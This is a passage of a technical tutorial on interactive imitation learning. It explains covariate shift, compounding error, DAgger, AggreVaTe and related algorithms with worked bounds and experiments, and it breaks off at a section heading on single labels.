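# Interactive imitation learning: human and model teachers as sources of corrections and rewards

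## What goes wrong when an agent only copies recorded demonstrations?

Interactive imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot, a driving program or a language model. The agent attempts the task itself, and a teacher, either a person or another model, corrects or scores what it did in the situations it reached. The methods grew out of ordinary imitation learning, which *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) defines as the study of algorithms that try to perform better by mimicking a teacher's decisions. Imitation suits tasks like driving, which people can demonstrate easily but find hard to program by hand. In its simplest form, the teacher records demonstrations and a program learns to reproduce the actions without further help from the teacher. This sometimes works very well, but it can also fail badly, for a reason that more recordings of the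 same kind may not fix. Interactive methods exist largely because of that failure.

### The setting

Suppose a program has to learn to steer a car from recordings of a person driving. The program is the *learner*, and the person is the *teacher*, whom many papers call the expert. A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment, here the car's position on the road, direction and speed. The learner usually has only a partial view of the state, here a camera image. An *action*, a, is what the driver does in that state, here a steering angle. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state; π* is the teacher's policy. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in one attempt at the task, and it can be large even for a short drive. Kieto (2026) points out in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* that a driving program acting 20 times a second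 makes 1,200 decisions in one minute (CARLA is a driving simulator).

Each step has a *cost* between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is off the road and 0 when it is on it. J(π) is the expected total cost over T steps when policy π drives. Many papers instead use a *reward*, which is high when things go well; in this example it is 1 minus the cost. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state to the end of the attempt if a given policy keeps driving. A car that is a metre from the verge and pointing at it still earns full reward for that step, but the value of its state is already low.

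The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in that state. Say the car near the verge has 100 steps left. If it steers left now, it stays on the road for all 100. If it holds straight, it leaves the road after 10 and stays off. If the current policy picks each action half the time, the state has a value of 55, so steering left has an advantage of +45 and holding straight has an advantage of −45.

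An imitation learner often has no access to these costs and rewards. It has a record of what the teacher did, so training has to use the learner's disagreement with the teacher as a substitute.

### Behaviour cloning

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, with no further contact with the teacher. Each training example pairs a state with the action the teacher took there. The algorithm looks for the policy with the smallest average loss, where the loss measures how far the policy's action differs from the teacher's. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) write the quantity to minimise as the expected value of ℓ(s, π) for states s drawn from d(π*), the distribution of states that the teacher visits.

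An agent that copies recorded demonstrations is trained only on states from d(π*), the distribution of states the demonstrator visits. Once the learner drives, its own actions help determine the next camera image, so the states come from a different distribution, d(π). Researchers call this difference *covariate shift*. Because of it, a low average loss over d(π*) does not guarantee a low loss over d(π).

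A learner that has copied a human driver well rarely makes mistakes, but at some point it steers slightly too far to the right. The camera image now looks different from most of the training images, because the human driver kept to the middle. The learner has had little practice with such images, so it is more likely to err again. A second error takes the car closer to the edge, where there are even fewer recordings to learn from. This process, in which one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely, is called *compounding error*.

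Testing a model on held-out recordings, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not catch this problem, because those recordings also come from the teacher's driving. In the video-game example in *An Invitation to Imitation*, the error on held-out frames was close to the training error, and a simple linear model could predict the steering well enough, yet the learned policy failed three or four times a lap.

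Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in Super Tux Kart from the game's images, using laps recorded by a person with a joystick. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Adding more recorded laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and hardly any contained a recovery. In a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning algorithm that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The player trained to copy it often got stuck against an obstacle, because the teacher had never been in that position and so had never demonstrated how to get out of it.

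This problem appeared in early work on neural-network driving. Around 1990, Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a converted van using about five minutes of human driving, as described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. He noticed that a driver who stays in the centre of the road never shows how to return to it. To supply the missing examples, he used software to shift and rotate each camera image, making 14 more in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to 6 degrees. A simple steering model calculated the correct steering angle for each. The van then drove on real roads at up to 20 miles per hour. This method requires knowing in advance which errors matter and having a formula for correcting them.

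### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the teacher, averaged over the teacher's states. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

In an ordinary prediction problem, where one error doesn't affect the next question, a model with error rate ε would make about Tε mistakes on T questions. The extra factor of T arises in imitation because the agent's actions affect which states it sees next.

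Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the teacher could have reached, so the training error applies. The chances of a first mistake, added up over all T steps, come to at most Tε, which gives one factor of T. After the first mistake, the training error gives no information about what the learner will do, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There can be up to T of these steps, which gives the other factor. In the lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) assume the same chance of error at every step and get εT(T − 1)/2, about half as much. The full T²ε allows for mistakes that cluster at the start, when the most steps remain.

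A calculation by Matti Kääriäinen from 2006, which Ross and colleagues give in a footnote, turns this into actual numbers. A learner has to predict a sequence of T labels, each 0 or 1, and uses the previous label as an input. During training that input is always the correct label. At test time it is the learner's own last prediction. If the error rate in training is ε, the expected number of mistakes at test time can be as high as

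T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2

The formula follows from a recursion. Suppose a wrong input turns what would have been a right answer into a wrong one, and let pₜ be the probability that prediction t is wrong. Prediction t is wrong if the previous label was right and the learner slips, or if the previous label was wrong and the learner does not slip. So pₜ = (1 − pₜ₋₁)ε + pₜ₋₁(1 − ε). Starting from p₀ = 0, this gives pₜ = [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]/2, and summing the T terms gives the formula.

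For a horizon of T = 100 decisions and an error rate of ε = 0.001, (0.998)¹⁰¹ is about 0.817, so the expected number of mistakes is 50 − 45.77 + 0.5, or about 4.7. It would be 0.1 if one mistake did not make later ones more likely. The table uses the same error rate for other horizons, including the 1,200 decisions of a one-minute drive.

| Steps (T) | Mistakes if errors were independent (Tε) | Kääriäinen's example | Upper bound (T²ε) |
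|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 1.2 | 373 | 1,440 |

The bound in the last row is useless, since an agent can't make 1,440 mistakes in 1,200 steps. The growth in the example also slows down. A reply under John Langford's weblog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, which credits Kääriäinen with the argument, explains that errors start to cancel over long sequences, because a second error flips the label back, and the total settles near T/2. Driving errors seldom cancel this way, since a second steering error seldom puts a car back on the road.

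### How much of this happens in practice

The bound describes the worst case. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that reaches it, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. Many tasks are easier, though, and theorists have since proved better guarantees for cloning under such assumptions. Bagnell's conclusion that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching" is too strong as a general law. Kieto cloned a simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of recordings, and the resulting policy drove for hours without a collision. However, the road was otherwise empty, the simulator's map supplied the lane positions, and the result is the author's observation rather than a controlled measurement. The recordings also began from slightly random positions, up to 3 degrees and a quarter of a metre off, so they included a few of the off-centre states that a tidy demonstration lacks.

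Stronger systems on harder roads still show the gap. *LEAD* (2025) attributes most of the gap between its simulated driver and its teacher to the limits of cloning, including compounding errors. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on turns at junctions. On a benchmark that scores plans made on or near a human driver's path, the plans of four leading models succeeded on 86 to 95% of turns. When the same models drove themselves in simulators built from real driving logs, they passed 9 to 68% of turns, even though the scoring rule was more lenient.

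Those two figures come from different scenes, so part of the difference may have other causes. A comparison within one simulator is cleaner. Inside a junction, one model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2 to 3% of frames when it planned from positions in the human drive, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

In the same experiments, most of the models steered a drifting car back on straight stretches. The failures began inside the junction rather than with a slow drift off the road, when the model corrected too little for a heading error of a few degrees. When Gao and colleagues turned the car by 4 degrees at the entry, one model failed 14 of 44 turns that it otherwise passed, though only when the car pointed toward the outside of the turn. When they took failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's heading error, about half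 succeeded. Errors compound most where there are few recordings and the task leaves little room for error.

### What a teacher can supply

A *demonstration* is a recorded performance of the task, and it is only one of the things a teacher can give. The teacher must do the task well, using controls that the recorder can read. Because the teacher doesn't have to attend to the learner, demonstrations are convenient to collect, but they cover only the states the teacher reaches. Cloning also copies the teacher's faults. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even a perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly.

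With *corrective feedback*, the teacher shows or says what the learner should have done. In the racing game, the learner drives while the person keeps steering, and the program records the person's preferred angle without carrying it out. In robotics, the teacher more often steps in. Welte and Rayyes (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations, then run it on the robot, and a person corrects it when it errs. The teacher has to watch the learner and know the right action in positions that a competent driver would never get into. Giving corrections also takes time, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) counts the need for manual labels as a limit on scaling the approach.

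*Evaluative feedback* is a judgement of how good the learner's behaviour was, given as a score, a sign of approval or a comparison between two attempts. It requires the least skill from the teacher, since a passenger who cannot drive can still tell a smooth ride from a frightening one. But each judgement provides less guidance. A low score for a lap does not show which of a thousand steering decisions was at fault, or what would have been better.

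A score can convey how much a mistake matters, which a plain correction cannot. A learner that only tries to match the teacher's actions gives the same weight to a steering error that brushes the kerb as to one that ends in a wall. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) observed that earlier interactive methods neither needed nor used information about the cost of actions. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes one remedy, which is to replace the teacher's preferred action with an estimate of the cost still to come, or roughly how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from the learner's mistake.

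A teacher can give corrections and scores on any states, including those in old recordings. This feedback addresses covariate shift when it covers *on-policy data*, meaning states that the learner's current policy reaches. The learner acts, the teacher gives feedback on the resulting states, and the learner trains on that feedback in the next round. DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, is the standard way to do this with corrections.

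Gao and colleagues tested how much the choice of training states matters. They first trained a lane-keeping model that could not handle junctions on human driving logs, after which it passed 51% of the turns in one simulator. They then let it drive and labelled each state it reached with a path back to the human driver's line. The pass rate rose to 76%. Because they had also added new speed rules at this stage, they removed each change in turn. Removing the speed rules did not affect the turns, but removing the labels on the model's own states lowered results on each of three benchmarks by 9 to 15 percentage points. They also tried a variant of Pomerleau's remedy, deliberately pushing the car off its line and labelling the way back. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained for equally long, but it was no better than the control at the turns it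 drove by itself.

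## How does DAgger collect corrections, and why does that contain the errors?

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the learner retrains after each round on all the corrections collected so far. Ross and colleagues proved that, under conditions that matter in practice, training on this growing mix of old and new states produces a policy that does well on the states its own actions lead to.

### The algorithm

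A run of DAgger has N rounds.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π₁.
2. In round i, make one or more attempts at the task. At each step, carry out the teacher's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action with probability 1 − βᵢ.
3. For every state s along the way, record the pair (s, π*(s)), where π*(s) is the action the teacher would take there, whoever was in control.
4. Add the new pairs to D.
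5. Train the next policy, πᵢ₊₁, by supervised learning on the whole of D.
6. After round N, test the policies and return the best one.

With β₁ = 1, the teacher does all the driving in round 1, so the first trained policy is an ordinary behaviour clone. The simplest version sets β to 0 for every later round. In the racing game, a person drives lap 1 and the program trains on it. The program then drives lap 2 while the person moves a joystick that has no effect on the kart, and the program trains on both laps. By round 20 it has about 20,000 labelled images, and the person was driving for only the first 1,000 or so.

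A larger β keeps the teacher partly in control for longer. This helps in early rounds, when the policy makes many mistakes and can spend whole attempts in states that a better policy would never reach, so labelling them partly wastes the teacher's effort. Ross and colleagues suggest shrinking β by a constant factor each round, for example 1, 0.5, 0.25. Their proof requires the average of β over all rounds to go to zero, because the finished policy has to act alone. Even if the teacher takes only 5% of the actions, the learner has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 steps without help, so the labels describe states that the two reach together, which may be much safer than the states the learner reaches by itself.

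DAgger keeps old data partly to prevent forgetting. A driving policy trained only on its latest mistakes could learn to recover from the edge of the road but forget how to drive in the middle. Keeping old data also steadies training because, as Duisterhof and colleagues point out, each new dataset is a fraction of the total that shrinks toward zero. When all rounds are the same size, new labels make up half of the data after round 2 and a twentieth after round 20. Successive policies therefore tend to differ less and less, and the states that the next policy reaches come to resemble those it has trained on.

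### Forward training, SEARN and SMILe

Three earlier algorithms also trained the learner on states that its own actions had helped to cause, but all three were hard to use for long tasks.

*Forward training*, which Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, trains a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 1 learns from the teacher. The learner then runs that policy for one step, the teacher takes over, and the teacher's next action becomes training data for the policy for step 2. This continues to step T, so every policy trains on the states it will encounter in use, and later policies can learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. But a one-minute drive would need 1,200 policies, one for each decision, and the result is unusable until the last policy is ready.

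SEARN came from work on *structured prediction*, where the output has many linked parts, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word in a sentence. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) treats the tags as a sequence of decisions. The first policy takes the correct answers from the training data. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy, tries every possible action in each state, and lets the current policy finish the sequence to measure the resulting loss. A new classifier learns from these losses. At every decision, the next policy uses the new classifier with a small probability β and the old policy otherwise. (In DAgger, β is the weight of the teacher instead.) SEARN thus moves gradually from the correct answers to a policy that works without them.

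The proof holds only if the moves are very small. The SEARN theorem uses β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, which is more than nine million when T = 100. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic, and in practice they chose β and the stopping point by testing on held-out data. A more lasting obstacle for robots is that SEARN must try each action and then run the current policy to the end of the task.

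SMILe, which Ross and Bagnell also proposed in 2010, applies the same random choice between policies to imitation. It starts with a policy that always uses the teacher's action, and each round shifts some probability from the teacher to a newly trained policy. Its guarantee requires on the order of T² log T rounds. The final controller also picks a policy at random at every step, and some of those policies are poor. With the setting that Ross and colleagues used, the policy from round 1, a plain behaviour clone, still makes about 11% of the decisions after 20 rounds, more than any other policy in the mixture. DAgger replaced the mixture with a single policy that always makes the same choice in the same state.

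### No-regret learning

The proof for DAgger comes from *online learning*, a branch of theory about repeated decisions. In each round a learner commits to a policy, and only then finds out the loss function for that round. The loss functions can change from round to round in any way, even a hostile one. *Regret* is the difference between the learner's total loss and the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if the average regret per round goes to zero:

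(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ(N), where γ(N) → 0 as N grows

DAgger's retraining step is an online algorithm called Follow-the-Leader, which always picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far. Whether it is no-regret depends on the shape of the loss. In one example, the learner predicts a number between 0 and 1 in each round, then sees the true number, and its loss is the squared difference. Follow-the-Leader predicts the average of the numbers seen so far, which a new number barely changes after many rounds. Its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows.

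The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* give a case where the same rule, Follow-the-Leader, fails. In each round, the learner picks a number w between −1 and 1. The loss is w/2 in round 1, then alternates between −w and w. After each round, the best choice in hindsight is one end of the range, where the next loss is highest. Follow-the-Leader therefore keeps switching ends and loses 1 in every round after the first, while a learner that stayed at 0 would lose nothing.

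The squared loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola. This keeps the best choice from changing abruptly between rounds. Ross and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss for this reason, although any other no-regret algorithm could replace Follow-the-Leader.

### From low regret to one good policy

In round i of DAgger, the learner runs its current policy πᵢ, and the teacher labels the states that πᵢ reaches. For any policy π, ℓᵢ(π) is the average loss of π on those states, measured against the teacher's labels. So ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the loss of πᵢ on its own states, which is the loss that matters when the learner is in control.

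Let ε(N) be the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. By the definition of regret, the average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is at most ε(N) + γ(N). At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its loss on the states it causes itself is at most ε(N) + γ(N).

Suppose the first four policies disagree with the teacher on 30%, 10%, 3% and 1% of their own states, and every later one disagrees on 1%. After 100 rounds the average is 1.4%, so at least one policy disagrees on 1.4% or less. The poor early rounds still count, but their effect on the average shrinks with each further round. If the best single policy disagrees on 1% of the pooled states, the average regret, which is the difference between these two rates, is 0.4 percentage points.

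According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, either the pooled examples become too hard for the learner to fit, or some round of DAgger produces a policy that closely matches the teacher over the whole task. In the first case, a high training error reveals the problem, whereas a behaviour clone can drive off the road despite a low training error.

The guarantee does not apply to the last policy in particular, so step 6 tests them all. Picking one policy at random and using it for a whole attempt gives the same guarantee on average. Bagnell writes that the last policy is often good enough in practice.

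### From few disagreements to low cost

A low rate of disagreement is useful only if disagreements are cheap. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the teacher finish the task. The *recovery cost*, μ, is the largest possible value of Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) in any state the learner reaches. In words, it is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over right after it. (Ross and colleagues write u.)

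Now compare the learner with the teacher by swapping one for the other, one step at a time. Let hₜ be a drive in which the learner controls the first t steps and the teacher controls the rest. Then h₀ is the teacher's own drive, h_T is the learner's, and the difference between them is a sum of T small changes:

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ [J(hₜ) − J(hₜ₋₁)], for t = 1 to T

In both hₜ and hₜ₋₁ the learner controls the first t − 1 steps, so both arrive at step t in the same states with the same probabilities. At step t the learner acts in hₜ and the teacher acts in hₜ₋₁. After that the teacher finishes both drives. If learner and teacher choose the same action at step t, the two drives cost the same. If they differ, the extra cost is at most μ. Writing εₜ for the probability that they differ at step t, each change adds at most μεₜ. If ε is the average of the εₜ, the total is

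J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε

DAgger's bound lacks the cloning bound's second factor of T because ε already includes loss in the states that follow the learner's mistakes, so each disagreement adds only its own loss.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner disagrees with the teacher 0.1 times per attempt on average. On a wide road where the teacher can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, μ = 3 and the extra cost is at most 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. Beside a cliff, one wrong turn can ruin the whole attempt, so μ = 100 and the bound is 10. The cloning bound, T²ε, is also 10, so interaction cannot improve the guarantee when even the teacher could not recover from the mistake.

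The cliff comparison uses the same ε for both methods, although the two error rates are measured on different states. Cloning only has to match the teacher on the teacher's own orderly drives, while DAgger also has to match the teacher in awkward positions. A simple model may fit those positions less well, so DAgger's ε can be higher.

Many tasks have a small μ. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the teacher, μ is at most 1, because there are no more disagreements once the teacher takes over. Ross and colleagues argue that μ also does not grow with T when the teacher can return to its usual states within a few steps.

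### What the guarantee assumes

The proof needs a no-regret learner, a teacher who can label any state, and a class of policies that can fit the labels.

The no-regret condition is the most technical of these and the one that fails most often in theory. The natural loss for imitation, which is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, is not convex. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) constructed tasks, some only three steps long, in which regret under this loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds for every algorithm that takes its policies from the original class. Their remedy is to allow mixtures of policies, which brings back some of the randomness that DAgger had removed. Most users instead train on a smoother substitute, such as the squared error. The substitute must never be smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, or the step from disagreements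 to costs fails.

Neural networks also break the convexity assumption, because their loss is generally not convex in their weights. According to Bagnell, formal results existed in 2015 only for simpler learners such as linear predictors and kernel machines, though DAgger often worked well without such results. *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* (Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt, 2022) offers a partial explanation for linear and other tractable models. It proves that if the policy class contains the teacher's policy, DAgger's total regret stays below a constant however many rounds it runs. For wider classes of policies, it adds a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps each new policy from moving too far.

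A planning program can compute an action for any state, but a human teacher often finds it hard to say how they would steer a vehicle that does not respond to them.

The policy class limits how small ε can be. If the learner's model can represent the teacher's policy exactly, an assumption called *realizability*, some policy fits every label and ε(N) is zero. Otherwise, more rounds reduce only the regret. A learner with less information than its teacher runs into this limit. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned from a human pilot, with DAgger, to fly between trees. It flew nearly as well as the pilot, using only its current camera image. But when it dodged a tree, the tree left the picture, and the aircraft sometimes hit that tree sideways while avoiding another. More labels could not have solved this, because the learner had no memory of the tree.

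### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task.

In Super Tux Kart, a person was the teacher, and the linear controller turned a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen into a joystick position five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels, and each method ran for 20 rounds. SMILe improved on the behaviour clone but still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after 15, by which time the person had given about 50 minutes of steering. It also drove more smoothly than SMILe. All the methods received the same number of labels, so DAgger's advantage came from which game states were labelled.

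This result is much better than the theory guarantees. For a finite number of attempts, the bound includes an extra term for sampling error. At 95% confidence, with one attempt in each of 20 rounds, that term is about 0.55 times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about a policy trained over 20 laps. But the evidence is narrow, since it covers one track at a fixed speed.

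In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner received only features of the screen and selected which of four buttons to press five times a second. Each round added 5,000 labels. The score was the average distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

All the interactive methods learned to get free of the obstacles that had trapped the behaviour clone, because their early failures added examples of being stuck to the training data. DAgger went further than SMILe, and further than SEARN at every setting Ross and colleagues tried.

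The Mario experiment also varied β, the planner's share of the actions. DAgger reached a distance of 2,980 when the planner played only in round 1, and 3,030 when its share halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that an occasional action by the planner freed Mario when he was stuck, so the early rounds collected more varied states instead of near-identical frames. The gain is under 2%, so it is weak evidence for mixing. Too much mixing clearly slowed learning. When β shrank by only 10% a round, the planner still chose about one action in seven in round 20, and the policy was still improving when the experiment ended. Even the best version covered only about 70% of an average stage.

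The handwriting task had about 6,600 words, already cut into images of single letters. The learner read each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own guess at the previous one. The dataset's correct labels served as the teacher, so corrections required no extra labeling.

| Training method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| With the previous letter, always correct in training | 83.6% |
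| DAgger, with the learner's own guess at the previous letter | 85.5% |

DAgger removed about 12% of the errors that remained when training always supplied the correct previous letter, a far smaller gain than in the games. SEARN did about as well as DAgger on this letter-recognition task when each new policy entirely replaced the old one, a setting that made it unstable in Super Mario Bros. Ross and colleagues explain that a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same. In the games, the learner's actions change nearly everything it sees.

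### When some mistakes matter more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, and near a cliff this can produce a very bad policy. In an extreme example from Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper, a policy immediately drives a car off the cliff and then matches the teacher easily, because the teacher would just keep the wheel straight. That policy can have very few disagreements and still be the worst one available. The bound μTε accounts for this, since μ is huge near the cliff, but the training does nothing to avoid it.

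The proposed remedy is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), in which the teacher supplies the long-run cost of an action. In each attempt, the learner drives until a randomly chosen step t and tries an action a, then the teacher drives to the end. The program records the state, the step, the action and the total cost from that step on, which estimates Q*(s, a). As in DAgger, the learner retrains on all the records collected so far. It looks for actions with a low long-run cost, for example by fitting a model that predicts Q* and choosing the action with the lowest prediction.

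The difference matters when no available policy can copy the teacher everywhere. Suppose policy A departs from the teacher on 3% of its steps, all on open road, where each error has an extra cost of 1. Policy B departs on 1% of its steps, all at the cliff edge, where each error has an extra cost of 80. DAgger ranks B higher because it disagrees with the teacher less often. AggreVaTe ranks A higher because its average extra cost per step is 0.03, compared with 0.8 for B.

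Li and Zhang treat a plain correction as assigning the full recovery cost μ to every action except the teacher's, whereas AggreVaTe assigns each action its actual extra cost, which is never more than μ. AggreVaTe's guarantee therefore has no separate μ. As the rounds go on, the average cost of the policies in the sequence comes to at most J(π*) + Tε, where ε is now the average extra long-run cost of the best policy in the class. Using costs also makes it possible for the learner to do better than the teacher, because it can find actions that lead to a lower cost than the teacher's choice. DAgger would treat those actions as mistakes.

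This information is slow to collect, because one attempt of 1,000 steps gives DAgger 1,000 labels but gives AggreVaTe a single cost. AggreVaTe also requires carrying out the trial action, whatever the consequences, which is easier in a simulator than near a real cliff. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable and then refining it with a smaller number of costs. In structured prediction, a program can often calculate the costs from the correct answer without running anything. SEARN's users had already been using the cost of finishing with the correct answers as a shortcut, instead of the cost of finishing with the current policy, and AggreVaTe's proof justified this.

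The costs also assume that someone as skilled as the teacher will finish the task, which can mislead a weaker learner. Suppose a short route to a goal follows a narrow road with a drop on each side, and a longer route is safe. The teacher can drive the narrow road, so its long-run cost from there is low, and AggreVaTe steers the learner toward it. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on that road, the learner eventually falls, even though it could have managed the long route. Ross and Bagnell describe a variant that reverses the roles. The teacher drives up to a random step, the learner tries an action, and the learner's current policy finishes the task. The costs then reflect what the learner can do, but the variant is reliable only if the teacher's states are close to those that a good policy in the learner's class would visit.

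Adding costs does not settle which policy to keep. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, showed that AggreVaTe's policies can get steadily worse. In their example, a policy is a single number x, which the learner plays twice. The first action has no cost but puts the system in state 10x, and the second costs the squared distance between x and that state. The best choice is x = 0, which has zero total cost. The teacher's action always equals the state, so after the learner plays 1, the label is 10. Each retraining sets x to the average of the labels so far, so x starts at 1 and becomes 10, 55, 220 and so on.

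If the first action had moved the system by less than the action's own size, the same procedure would have converged to 0. Convergence depends on how strongly a change in the policy changes the states, compared with how strongly the loss constrains the policy. Cheng and Boots prove that the last policy converges when the loss has the stronger effect, and that a regularisation term can restore convergence when it does not.

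## When does asking the teacher beat collecting more demonstrations?

For years, the main theoretical argument for corrections was that they slow the growth of error with the horizon T. The error bound for behaviour cloning grows with T², while DAgger's grows in proportion to T when the recovery cost μ is small. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of this gap came from the way theorists had analysed cloning. Under standard assumptions, cloning error also grows only in proportion to T, and no interactive method can do better in general. Researchers have since responded by changing the assumptions, starting with how to count the teacher's effort.

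### Where the extra factor of T came from

Suppose the learner chooses among B possible policies after seeing n demonstrations, each a full attempt of T steps. Let R be the largest possible total reward in one attempt, so R = T if every step can earn up to 1. The *shortfall* is the teacher's expected total reward minus the learner's.

The older argument has two steps. A policy that fits all n demonstrations has an error rate per step of at most about log B / n, and an error rate of ε causes a shortfall of at most RTε. Leaving out constants and a term for confidence, this gives

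shortfall ≤ RT log B / n

which is T² log B / n when R = T.

Each step can be exact in some problem, but both cannot be exact in the same one. In attempts of T = 100 steps, a policy that disagrees with the teacher on 0.1% of steps does so 100 times in 1,000 attempts. If those disagreements fall in 100 different attempts, they can spoil a tenth of all attempts, but they are easy to detect because about one demonstration in ten contradicts the policy. If they all fall in a single attempt, they spoil only that one, though a few hundred demonstrations will probably miss them. The older argument treats errors as if they were both as damaging as scattered ones and as hard to detect as clustered ones.

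Foster and colleagues instead use ρ, the probability that the learner and teacher disagree at least once during an attempt. If they never disagree, the learner's attempt is the same as the teacher's, so the shortfall is at most Rρ. Covariate shift doesn't increase ρ, because the two attempts are identical until the first disagreement, and ρ is therefore the same whether the teacher or the learner is in control.

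That leaves the size of ρ. A policy with a given ρ fits all n demonstrations by luck with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, or about e^(−ρn). With B candidates, the chance that any of them does so is at most B times that, which is small once ρ is well above log B / n. So

shortfall ≤ R log B / n

again leaving out constants. With T = R = 1,000, a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the older bound is about 13,800, although nobody can lose more than 1,000. The new bound is about 14. DAgger's guarantee, μT log B / n, comes to 69 for 1,000 fully labelled attempts if μ = 5.

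This result uses ordinary behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, which for each recorded action is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that the learner gives to that action. Summed over a demonstration, the log loss measures how likely the learner is to reproduce the whole attempt. Language models train on the same loss. Foster and colleagues also prove that counting wrong actions gives the same guarantee if the fit is perfect. If training stops short of a perfect fit, counting wrong actions can bring back the extra factor of T, which the log loss avoids.

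### Why corrections cannot improve on this in general

Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, in which every method has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n. This includes methods that ask the teacher for corrections at every state of every attempt.

A driving example with the same features shows why. Suppose one drive in n takes place entirely on ice, and the two candidate policies differ only on ice. A learner that gets n drives has about a 37% chance of never seeing ice. It then has to guess between the policies, and a wrong guess loses 1 point at every step of an icy drive. Averaged over all drives, the shortfall is about 0.18 × T/n. Corrections don't help, because the learner's own driving doesn't make ice more common.

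If the course had a patch of ice, an interactive method that deliberately sent the learner there could do better. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind, in which the learner can identify the teacher's policy in a few attempts. DAgger does not benefit because it labels the states the learner happens to reach and never seeks out informative ones.

The result requires realizability (the teacher's policy is one of the B candidates) and one policy shared across all time steps. If the learner can choose a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, the number of combinations multiplies with every step, so log B grows in proportion to T. Cloning then needs on the order of T² demonstrations again, while a version of DAgger still scales with μT. Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical work shares one policy across steps.

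The teacher must also be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. If it chooses its actions randomly in a given state, the bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and T² demonstrations can be necessary even with a single shared policy. Interaction does not remove this requirement in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game Beamrider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The teachers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each clone had its teacher's architecture but fresh random weights, which guaranteed realizability. They scaled the scores so that the teacher earned 1 at every horizon. On Walker2d, the clone's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon. On Beamrider, it fell slightly, possibly because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

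In two other tasks, the shortfall did grow with the horizon, slightly when the learner steered a car around obstacles on a grid and clearly when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer, and a rough measure of the size of the networks' weights supports their explanation. These experiments tested how cloning scales with T but did not include an interactive method, so they do not show whether DAgger would have done better.

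### Paying for single labels

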